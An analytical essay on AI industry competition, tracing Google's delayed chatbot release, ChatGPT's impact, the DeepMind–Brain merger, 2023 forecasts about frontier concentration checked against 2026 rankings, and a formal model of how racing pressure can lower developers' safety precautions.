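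When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies. Shazeer later explained that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." The company's software, released in 2022, let people talk to imitations of figures such as Socrates.

According to current and former employees, executives worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Search advertising works because people scan a page of results and sometimes click on a paid one. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements. It also sends fewer readers to the websites that supplied the information, and Google had long been in disputes with publishers about traffic.

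Google's executives also refused to give a few outside researchers access to Meena, and concern for the company's reputation explains this refusal better than the threat to advertising or concern for the public. Giving them access would not have cost Google any search revenue, and the researchers could have helped find the chatbot's faults before millions of people met them. But any outsider with access could have published an embarrassing conversation. Shazeer's recollection is similar. He thought large companies were weighing how much they could lose from a product that "can say anything" against how little they expected to gain.

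Google had also been through two public disputes over this technology. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and complained to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference that May and dropped the idea when his claims began to cause arguments inside the company. He may overstate his part in the decision, but such a decision would be consistent with the rest of Google's behaviour.

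The cost of running a chatbot probably mattered less at this stage. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, estimated that an exchange with a large language model cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search. Across billions of searches a day, that would be a serious problem, so Google had good reason not to put LaMDA into every results page. But it doesn't justify refusing a small demonstration, and the accounts of the refusals in 2020 and 2021 do not mention cost.

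Still, the safety reason was not a pretext. Google gave it in 2020, before it had a competitor's success to explain away, and LaMDA's test results two years later supported it. "Safety" at Google mostly meant avoiding offensive, biased or false output, which the company also had to avoid to protect its reputation. Executives could sincerely hold both motives because, until late 2022, both led to the same decision.

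### Was ChatGPT an attack on Google?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It passed one million users within a week, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The release had a large effect on Google, which the evidence suggests OpenAI did not intend.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it described it as a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback. Altman later testified to the same effect, but his testimony deserves less weight because two directors had criticised him for not telling the board about the release. Still, the description fits what OpenAI did, which was to release an improved InstructGPT while keeping the finished GPT-4 in testing. If OpenAI had wanted to do as much damage to Google as possible, it would have had good reason to wait for the stronger model. Gwern's judgement that nobody at OpenAI foresaw ChatGPT's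 popularity also supports the description.

In another account, competition did matter, but the competitor was Anthropic. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. This is a reviewer's paraphrase, and Mallaby's closest access was to Hassabis, who was not at OpenAI and had no reason to be generous to it. But The New York Times also reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first and gave their staff about two weeks to get an older model ready.

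The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's leaders could have hurried to avoid coming second and still expected a modest response. The low expectations are better supported, because they match the choice of model and the way OpenAI presented it. Reporting gives decent support for the hurry, but the claim that a rumour about Anthropic caused it has the weakest support. If that claim is true, a mistaken belief about Anthropic, another small laboratory, led OpenAI to release the chatbot that ended Google's caution.

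### Code red, Bing and Bard

In the second week of December, Google's employees asked their leaders whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had "had Lamda for a while". Pichai and Dean replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more because people trust its answers, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) carried. Dean said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. He also said that Google was looking to get language models into real products. Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* that James Manyika, a senior vice-president, spoke at a conference the same month about the "extraordinary range of risks" in these technologies.

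Google was already changing course in private. The Next Web repeats reports that ChatGPT led Google's management to issue a "code red" about the search business. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, uses the same phrase for Pichai's demand that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model. Both accounts are second-hand, and they differ on whether the emergency concerned search or research, though it probably concerned both. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak identified the fear that language models might replace Google as people's "entry point" to the internet.

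Meta released a public chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, months before ChatGPT, but few people cared. In a press report that Kowatek reposted, LeCun blamed Meta for being "overly careful about content moderation". BlenderBot changed the subject when users asked about religion, while ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. LeCun's explanation is incomplete, since ChatGPT was also much more capable, but such comparisons made caution look like a competitive disadvantage. Current and former employees of Google and Meta told the same reporters that they now felt pressure to move faster.

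On 7 February 2023, two weeks after announcing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Microsoft deliberately challenged Google by presenting a new version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft could gain a lot from changing how people searched and had little search advertising revenue to lose. Nadella said in an interview that day that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

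Google had tried to act first by announcing Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February. It said it was testing Bard and planned to release it widely within weeks. A sample answer in its advertising credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reporters noticed the error on 8 February, the day Google showed Bard again at an event in Paris, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Mollman (2023) wrote that Google employees found the demonstration "demoralizing" and questioned Pichai about his plans for AI and search at a meeting in early March.

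Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors, as Fox Business notes, but its shares did not fall in the same way. This gives some support to what Dean had told employees, that a mistake would hurt Google more than a smaller or less trusted competitor. The comparison is imperfect because investors were also reacting to the possibility of Microsoft taking some of Google's search business.

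Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The following month, an interviewer asked Pichai whether Bard was producing many hallucinations (invented facts). According to Murray (2023), Pichai answered that this was "expected" and that no one had solved the problem. Murray added that Google had given Bard a button for checking its answers with an ordinary search.

Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which is probably true, but the fault that had worried executives most was still there. A year earlier, that fault had been a reason to wait. By March 2023, waiting had become the greater commercial risk, because the longer people used ChatGPT or Bing, the more likely they were to lose the habit of using Google. Google's spokesman came close to admitting this when he said that the company often reassesses its conditions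 for a release and that there was now a lot of excitement.

ChatGPT also showed Google that the public was far more tolerant of hallucinations than the company had assumed. Hassabis later conceded this to Mallaby, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer. This was a good reason to relax the old policy if its aim was to protect Google's reputation, but a weaker one if the aim was to keep people from being misled, since a user who doesn't mind errors in general may still believe a particular one.

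### What the merger changed

Google had begun bringing DeepMind closer before it announced the merger with Google Brain on 20 April 2023. In February, Alphabet moved DeepMind from "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for ventures without an immediate return, to its corporate costs. According to Alba and Love, Alphabet explained that DeepMind's technology was now going into its other businesses.

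The merged unit was backed by what Pichai called "the computational resources of Google". Brain and DeepMind, formerly rivals inside the company, would now pool their staff and computers to build a single series of what Pichai described as "powerful, multimodal AI models", which work with images and sound as well as text. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis published figures for how much compute this freed, but pooling mattered even if the total stayed the same, because one very large training run needs far more chips at once than either of two smaller runs.

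Dean, who had run Google's AI research, gave up managing large teams and became chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. He and Hassabis were to lead the most important technical projects, starting with the new models. Manyika took over the parts of Google Research less related to the race, such as quantum computing, health and privacy. Researchers in the merged unit had less freedom to choose what they studied. DeepMind had been known inside Google for work that might never reach a Google product, but its main project was now a model that the company intended to put into as many products as it could.

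Many people expected the merger to fail, Mallaby said in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises. The two groups were eight time zones apart and had to combine in the middle of a race. He credits much of its success to the "strike team", a method Hassabis had brought from the video-game industry. DeepMind normally let its researchers follow their own ideas, but when one looked ready, managers moved everyone onto a single body of code with a defined goal. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, this way. Brain had nothing similar. This account probably gives Hassabis's side too much weight, since Mallaby spent more than 30 hours talking to him, and Brain's engineers had trained PaLM, a larger model than any DeepMind had published.

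Hassabis described the race in military terms. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". The LessWrong *Book review* dates the remark to five months after ChatGPT's release, around the time of the merger. TBPN Digest gives a slightly different version and dates it to the week ChatGPT went viral, when Mallaby was proposing the book. The later date is more likely. According to *Book review* on Substack, Mallaby has said that he arranged his access to Hassabis a week before the launch, and Microsoft's challenge to Google became obvious only with Bing.

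Knowles got the impression from the book that Hassabis accepted Pichai's demand for a language model but would rather use AI against disease and climate change than to improve people's emails. Hassabis had spent years trying to make DeepMind independent of Google, and he was now running Google's most urgent commercial project. He has since told Mallaby that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI, because at this stage scientific progress consists of making the next language model. He may sincerely believe this, though it is also a comfortable view for someone in his position.

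Google announced Gemini, the merged unit's first flagship model, on 6 December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4. It came in three sizes, the smallest of which was for phones. Bard began using the middle one, Gemini Pro, the same day, but Google did not release the largest, Gemini Ultra, to the public until February 2024. Google reported that Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, but to get this result it had the model work through each question many times and combined the answers. When Google gave Ultra five examples and a single attempt, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4, it scored 83.7%. Google had roughly caught up with a model that OpenAI had finished training 16 months earlier.

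Google took longer to turn this into a lead. By late 2025, Gemini had improved so much that OpenAI declared its own "code red," as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* recounts.

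## Who was expected to stay at the frontier after 2023, and were the forecasts right?

In 2023 Anthropic, a Google engineer, a firm of chip analysts, two economists and a British regulator gave views on who would stay at the frontier after ChatGPT. Most of them did not separate the question of whether more than a few companies can afford to train the best models from the question of whether a single company can keep the lead. Forecasts that only a few companies would stay at the frontier have been fairly accurate so far. But no company has kept the lead, which changed at least four times in 2026 on one widely used index.

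### Why the leaders might pull away

Anthropic made the boldest forecast. In fundraising documents that reached the press in April 2023, it told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. VentureBeat reported that the company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI. Most of its previous $580 million round had come from Sam Bankman-Fried and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had since gone bankrupt. Anthropic therefore needed new backers, and the forecast gave them a reason to invest quickly.

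Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, thought the race could be over even sooner. He wrote in an internal email that whoever releases a new kind of product first wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and that weeks could sometimes make the difference. Schillace was writing about products, while Anthropic was writing about models, so a company could take the lead in deployment within weeks and still fall behind in capability a year or two later.

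The fullest economic argument came from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) They thought the frontier tended towards natural monopoly, which means that one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use the model, while serving each user costs little:

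cost per user = F/q + v

F is the cost of training, q is the number of users, and v is the cost of serving one user. The training cost per user, F/q, shrinks as the number of users grows, so the developer with the most users has the lowest cost per user.

Rising training costs make this advantage larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Suppose a frontier model cost $100 million to train in 2023. At that rate, a frontier model in 2026 would cost 2.4³ times as much, or about $1.4 billion. To recover that cost, a developer with 200 million users would need $7 from each, and one with 5 million users would need $280. The smaller developer would have to charge far more for a model that was no better, or find someone to cover its losses.

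Vipra and Korinek listed several other advantages of size. One company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce, and a large company can secure them first. A popular model may become more useful as more people and businesses build around it. They concluded that only one or a few producers might remain at the frontier, while competition behind it would be intense.

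That conclusion covers quite different outcomes, and the economics don't settle which is more likely. Even if one company could serve everyone most cheaply, others can survive as long as they cover their costs. Let M be what the whole industry earns in a year after paying to serve its users, and suppose n similar companies divide it equally. Each can pay for a training run a year if M/n is at least F, so the market has room for

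n ≤ M/F

companies. If F is $1.4 billion and M is $5 billion, three can stay. If M then grows faster than F, there is room for more. Vipra and Korinek themselves thought the market might eventually include the whole economy, which would make M enormous. Against this, competition lowers prices and therefore M.

The leaders could also respond to a newcomer by cutting their prices or releasing a better model they had held back, leaving the newcomer with a billion-dollar model that few people wanted. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund a new developer even when the market could support one. This risk makes Anthropic's forecast easier to believe than cost alone does.

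### Why the lead might not last

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. He argued this in a memo that he circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, where Patel and Ahmad (2023) said they disagreed with it.

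Sernau expected the challenge to come from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta had released the code of its language model LLaMA in February but withheld its parameters, which leaked about a week later. Within a month, volunteers had taught LLaMA to follow instructions and made it run on a laptop. Sernau wrote that the volunteers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM.

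They could do this cheaply by using a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, which are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA keeps these fixed and learns a small correction to each matrix. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. If the correction is the product of two thin matrices, one measuring 10,000 by 4 and the other 4 by 10,000, only 80,000 numbers have to be learned, or 1,250 times fewer. People could also add one correction on top of another, so improvements by different volunteers accumulated. A company that trained a new model from scratch would lose all the improvements made this way to the old one.

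Sernau therefore predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its policy. He also thought secrecy was pointless, because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and took what they knew with them. Others at Google still hoped to limit copying. Hassabis had told Time in January that the industry might have to publish its findings less openly, because some people were reading them without contributing anything.

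The memo's main weakness was that almost all the progress it described started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. LoRA makes it cheap to change how a model behaves, but someone still has to pay for the training that gives the model its underlying ability. The evidence that open models had nearly caught up was also thin. One comparison used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In another, people preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. When they did have a preference, they chose ChatGPT slightly more often.

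Sernau had noticed, however, that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, which Anthropic's forecast left out. Epoch's researchers estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, over three years. Even if chips got no cheaper, the model that cost $100 million in 2023 would then cost about $4.4 million in 2026, while the new frontier model cost $1.4 billion. Matching what the leaders sold a few years ago therefore gets easier even as joining them gets harder. Whether this hurts the leaders depends on how many customers will pay extra for the best model instead of using one that is good enough.

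SemiAnalysis made nearly the opposite forecast that August. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) divided developers into the "GPU-rich", with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, and the "GPU-poor". They expected researchers to have the most compute at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Musk's company X and Meta. They thought most open-source developers were wasting their time tuning small models for leaderboards that rewarded style. They expected European start-ups to fall behind for lack of investment, and well-known companies such as Hugging Face and Databricks to struggle unless they spent much more. They observed that top researchers were choosing employers partly by how many chips they could use.

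Forecasters predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of five by the end of 2023. Google was the most "compute rich" company in the world because it designed its own chips, called TPUs, and also bought Nvidia's. The forecasters were less sure that Google would be willing to release what it built.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more cautious. It published the first report of its review, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), in September after consulting about 70 interested parties. The report counted roughly 160 foundation models, some already obsolete, as Mondaq notes, and found that competition and innovation were significant at the time, according to Sidley's *AI Foundation Models*. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* (2023) quotes its warning that "a handful of firms" could gain market power in the longer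 term. The CMA was mainly concerned about access to chips, data and other inputs, and about ties between large companies and AI start-ups, according to JD Supra. Later events can't really refute the warning because it was conditional. Most of the 160 models were far from the frontier, so the count is weak evidence about competition there.

### The smaller developers and the newcomers

Three prominent start-ups gave up on developing frontier models between March and August 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection with Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan, and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. In June Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, which was building models that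 could operate other software, and hired its chief executive, David Luan. In August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, who had left when Google would not release LaMDA.

Inflection fits Patel and Nishball's forecast poorly, because it was on their list of companies with plenty of chips. It had far fewer users than ChatGPT and little revenue, so it would have needed another very large investment for each new generation of models. Its chips were enough to reach the frontier, or come close, but not to stay there. All three start-ups continued to exist as companies, and the incumbents hired the people they wanted without formally buying any of the start-ups. The CMA still decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

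Companies with enough money could still reach the frontier. Musk's xAI had models close to the best within about two years of its founding in March 2023. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and the combined company was worth $1.25 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta could pay for its models with advertising revenue. Its Muse Wonder came third in a November 2026 ranking by Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, as ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports. Neither company is a small newcomer like OpenAI in 2015.

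The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek looks more like an exception. It grew out of a hedge fund and released its V3 model in December 2024. By its own account, the final training run cost $5.6 million, including chip rental but not salaries or earlier experiments. A month later it released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 did about as well on many tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek benefited from the forces Sernau described, since it could build on published methods and knew from OpenAI's success that such a model was possible. But it caught up with an existing model, and it had more chips and money than the volunteers Sernau wrote about.

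Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, also released good open models but did not stay near the frontier. No European company had a model in the top ten of Arena's general ranking in November 2026. This fits Patel and Nishball's forecast about Europe, although some of the people who built Google's models work in London.

### How the lead changed hands

OpenAI led in deployment throughout 2023, and Vipra and Korinek called it the clear market leader. By the end of 2025, Google had shown that this lead was less secure than it looked. It released Gemini 3 in November and added it to its search engine and many other products the same day. In a memo on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees that this was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI delayed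 its plans for advertising and other projects to work on the chatbot.

ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, compared with Gemini's 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT's lead was larger than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who use a service only once or twice. Schillace was therefore partly right, since the first popular chatbot was still the most popular three years later. But its users did not give OpenAI a lasting lead in capability. Google and Anthropic had caught up in 2025, which suggests that feedback from users was not decisive.

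Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first in January 2026, narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Anthropic took the lead in early February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and Google passed it by four points later that month (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Google then fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the year. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which put it first again (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*).

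| 2026 | First on the Intelligence Index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 50 |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 53 |
| Later in February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57 |
| October, before the 28th | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 |
| From 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 |

Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests between February and October, so the earlier and later scores are not comparable. The table also leaves out any changes between March and September, so there may have been more than four.

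Google fell behind sharply in the middle of the year. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it the next month, but missed that date and another in July. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays happened because Google had not prioritized programming. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI's chatbot. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI had built programming tools that also proved useful for other office work. By August, Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

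Google also lost important staff. In one week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Some employees hoped to get rich by joining companies that would soon go public. Sernau had been right that knowledge would spread as researchers moved, but in 2026 it often spread between frontier developers, because they could pay the most. This helps the leaders stay close together much more than it helps volunteers working on laptops.

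When Hassabis gave up running DeepMind in August, SemiAnalysis argued in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of having the best model again "have dropped to zero". It blamed a slow and timid culture and Google's decision to sell much of its compute. It estimated that more than a fifth of the TPUs Google would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic, on top of the chips Anthropic already rented.

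This was a reversal for SemiAnalysis, which had expected Google's chips to overwhelm its competitors in 2023. Dylan Patel co-wrote both articles. The later one points to a gap in the earlier argument, since a company can own the most compute and still give its own researchers too little of it. Google also gains through its cloud business when Anthropic does well, so its managers have less reason than OpenAI's to put everything into having the best model. Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google could do very well from AI overall without being at the frontier.

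But the new forecast held for less than three months. Journal du Net's *Gemini 4* reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made available on 13 October, brought the company back to roughly the level of OpenAI and Anthropic after months outside the top five. Gemini 4 Carbon followed two weeks later and took a very small lead. It scored 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic was still better at programming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* notes that Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity companies. Anyone who takes "the best model" to mean one with a clear lead across most tasks could say that Google had not regained it, though no other developer had it either.

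Even the ranking of the leaders depends on the test. In the Arena ranking for 9 to 15 November, Carbon and Argon were effectively tied for first place and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. But in Arena's ranking for building web pages, Anthropic took the first three places and OpenAI the fifth and sixth. Arena ranks models by what users prefer, and users may not notice when a pleasant answer is wrong. Still, these differences are another reason to doubt that one developer is about to pull far ahead of the others.

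### How far behind the open models are

On the Intelligence Index, open models were only a few months behind the leading models in early 2026. GPT-5.2 led in January with a score of 50. In late February, GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had 50, while GPT-5.2 had 51. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, so GLM-5 was about two months behind it. By then Google had the top score, 57.

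Arena gives a longer lag. In mid-November the best Chinese model on its general list, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,487 points and Carbon had 1,526. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))

which is about 56%. Many users would barely notice this gap. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, had 1,503 points and was still ahead of every Chinese model on the list. By that comparison they were more than nine months behind. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8, from May, scored lower than Kimi K3, so the ratings do not track release dates well enough for a precise estimate. Anything between two months and a year seems defensible, depending on the task.

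Sernau expected a gap this small to ruin the leaders' business, but it has not. *Anthropic*, a report by the data company Sacra, uses figures from Anthropic's share prospectus and puts its revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second. Many customers evidently pay for the best model, or for the service and reliability that come with it. The price difference can be large. Carbon cost about 13 times as much per task on the Intelligence Index as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 32.

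Sernau was more accurate about cheaper models. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese open models offered the best value at lower prices. Vipra and Korinek had expected this kind of strong competition behind the frontier. Sernau had called Meta the one clear winner from open development, but Meta no longer led it.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast from 2023 | How many at the frontier? | Does one keep the lead? | Position in November 2026 |
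|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fundraising documents | Those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 | Left open | Good so far for a small group, but too early to judge fully |
| Sernau | Many, using open models | No | Right about the lead, wrong about what would end it |
| Patel and Nishball | About six companies with the most chips | Google would soon have far more compute than GPT-4 had used | Five of the six were still close; Google led only from late 2025, and not for long |
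| Vipra and Korinek | One or a few | Possible | A few |
| CMA | Perhaps a handful in the longer term | No forecast | Too conditional to score |

Anthropic's forecast was about the years after 2026, so it is too early to say whether the leaders are out of reach. The evidence so far favours a weaker version of the forecast, in which the leaders stay ahead but can still be caught. Kan and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the clear top three at the end of 2025, and the same three were within two points of one another in October 2026. Meta was not in that group in 2025. A year later it was nine points behind Carbon, but Arena's voters ranked it third. If Meta or xAI joins the top three in 2027, the claim that the leaders are out of reach will be wrong.

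Anthropic badly underestimated how much money it would need to stay at the frontier. In 2023 it wanted to raise $5 billion over two years. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 it raised $65 billion in one round, at a valuation of $965 billion. By then The Philadelphia Inquirer described OpenAI, the clear leader in 2023, as "playing catch-up" with Anthropic. Anthropic had gone from well behind to ahead of OpenAI within three years, which is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in the strict sense.

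The leaders' prices don't look like those of a monopoly either. OpenAI released a mid-tier model in late October at half the price of its predecessor, and Google was selling Argon at half price until the end of November. Vipra and Korinek would add that a company may cut prices to drive out weaker competitors, so low prices don't prove that competition is healthy. The judge in Musk's case against OpenAI doubted his separate claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had created a monopoly. In a remark after the verdict, which was not a ruling, she told the lawyers that "there's lots of competition in that particular industry", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*.

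More companies have stayed close to the frontier than one would expect from the cost argument alone, probably because the market grew so quickly. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Revenue therefore grew almost ninefold in ten months, while Epoch had found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. In the terms used earlier, M was growing faster than F, which leaves room for more companies. The comparison is rough because Sacra's figures are estimates, revenue is not profit, and training costs may have grown faster since Epoch measured them.

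Investors have also helped some developers stay at the frontier by covering their losses. OpenAI was projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026, as Axios reports, while Google was using less debt than the other large cloud companies to pay for its data centres. If investors became unwilling to cover such losses, Google and Meta could still pay for training with their advertising income. OpenAI would have to raise its revenue quickly or spend less on its next model.

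## When should competition make developers less safe, in theory?

Close competition was good for customers in 2026, but in the best-known formal model of an AI race, the danger is greatest when the competitors know they are close together.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described this model two years before OpenAI existed. Other researchers have since changed its assumptions and reached different conclusions, and some critics doubt that AI development is a race in the usual sense. Much of the disagreement is about how bad a rival's success would be compared with a catastrophe, and what each developer expects the others to do.

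### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of

c − s

wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is small, cutting corners decides almost everything.

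Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who feared an "AGI dictatorship", had a fairly high e.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams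 stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n

This gives s = μ/(ne), or 1 if the result is larger than 1.

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. It wins half the time, and half of its wins are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25. A team that dropped to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time and expect 0.238, and one that rose to 0.6 would win 40.5% of the time and expect 0.243, so neither change would raise its payoff. If both teams chose total safety, each would expect 0.5, twice as much, but either could then raise its payoff to 0.536 by dropping to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

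Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up would need a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is s = Δ/e, again with a maximum of 1. When e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ, up to that maximum. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is also 1, the average safety level is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

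In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
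| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is higher when teams know their positions in the race, because a small cut in safety can then gain them much more. For a team that doesn't know its position, such a cut only slightly improves its chance of winning. A runner-up that knows it is just behind can use the cut to turn certain defeat into certain victory, so the leader has to cut its own safety enough to make this unattractive.

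Some leaders also learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful and still win, but their added safety doesn't offset the risk from close races. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety. Only a quarter of races have a lead that large, and a larger lead adds nothing because safety can't go above 1. The remaining races leave an overall risk of 42%, even though the same two teams would be completely safe if they knew nothing.

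On this reasoning, a public ranking of models could make developers less careful, and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 might have done some good. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder for developers to build the trust they would need to agree on safer practices.

Adding teams almost always raises the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

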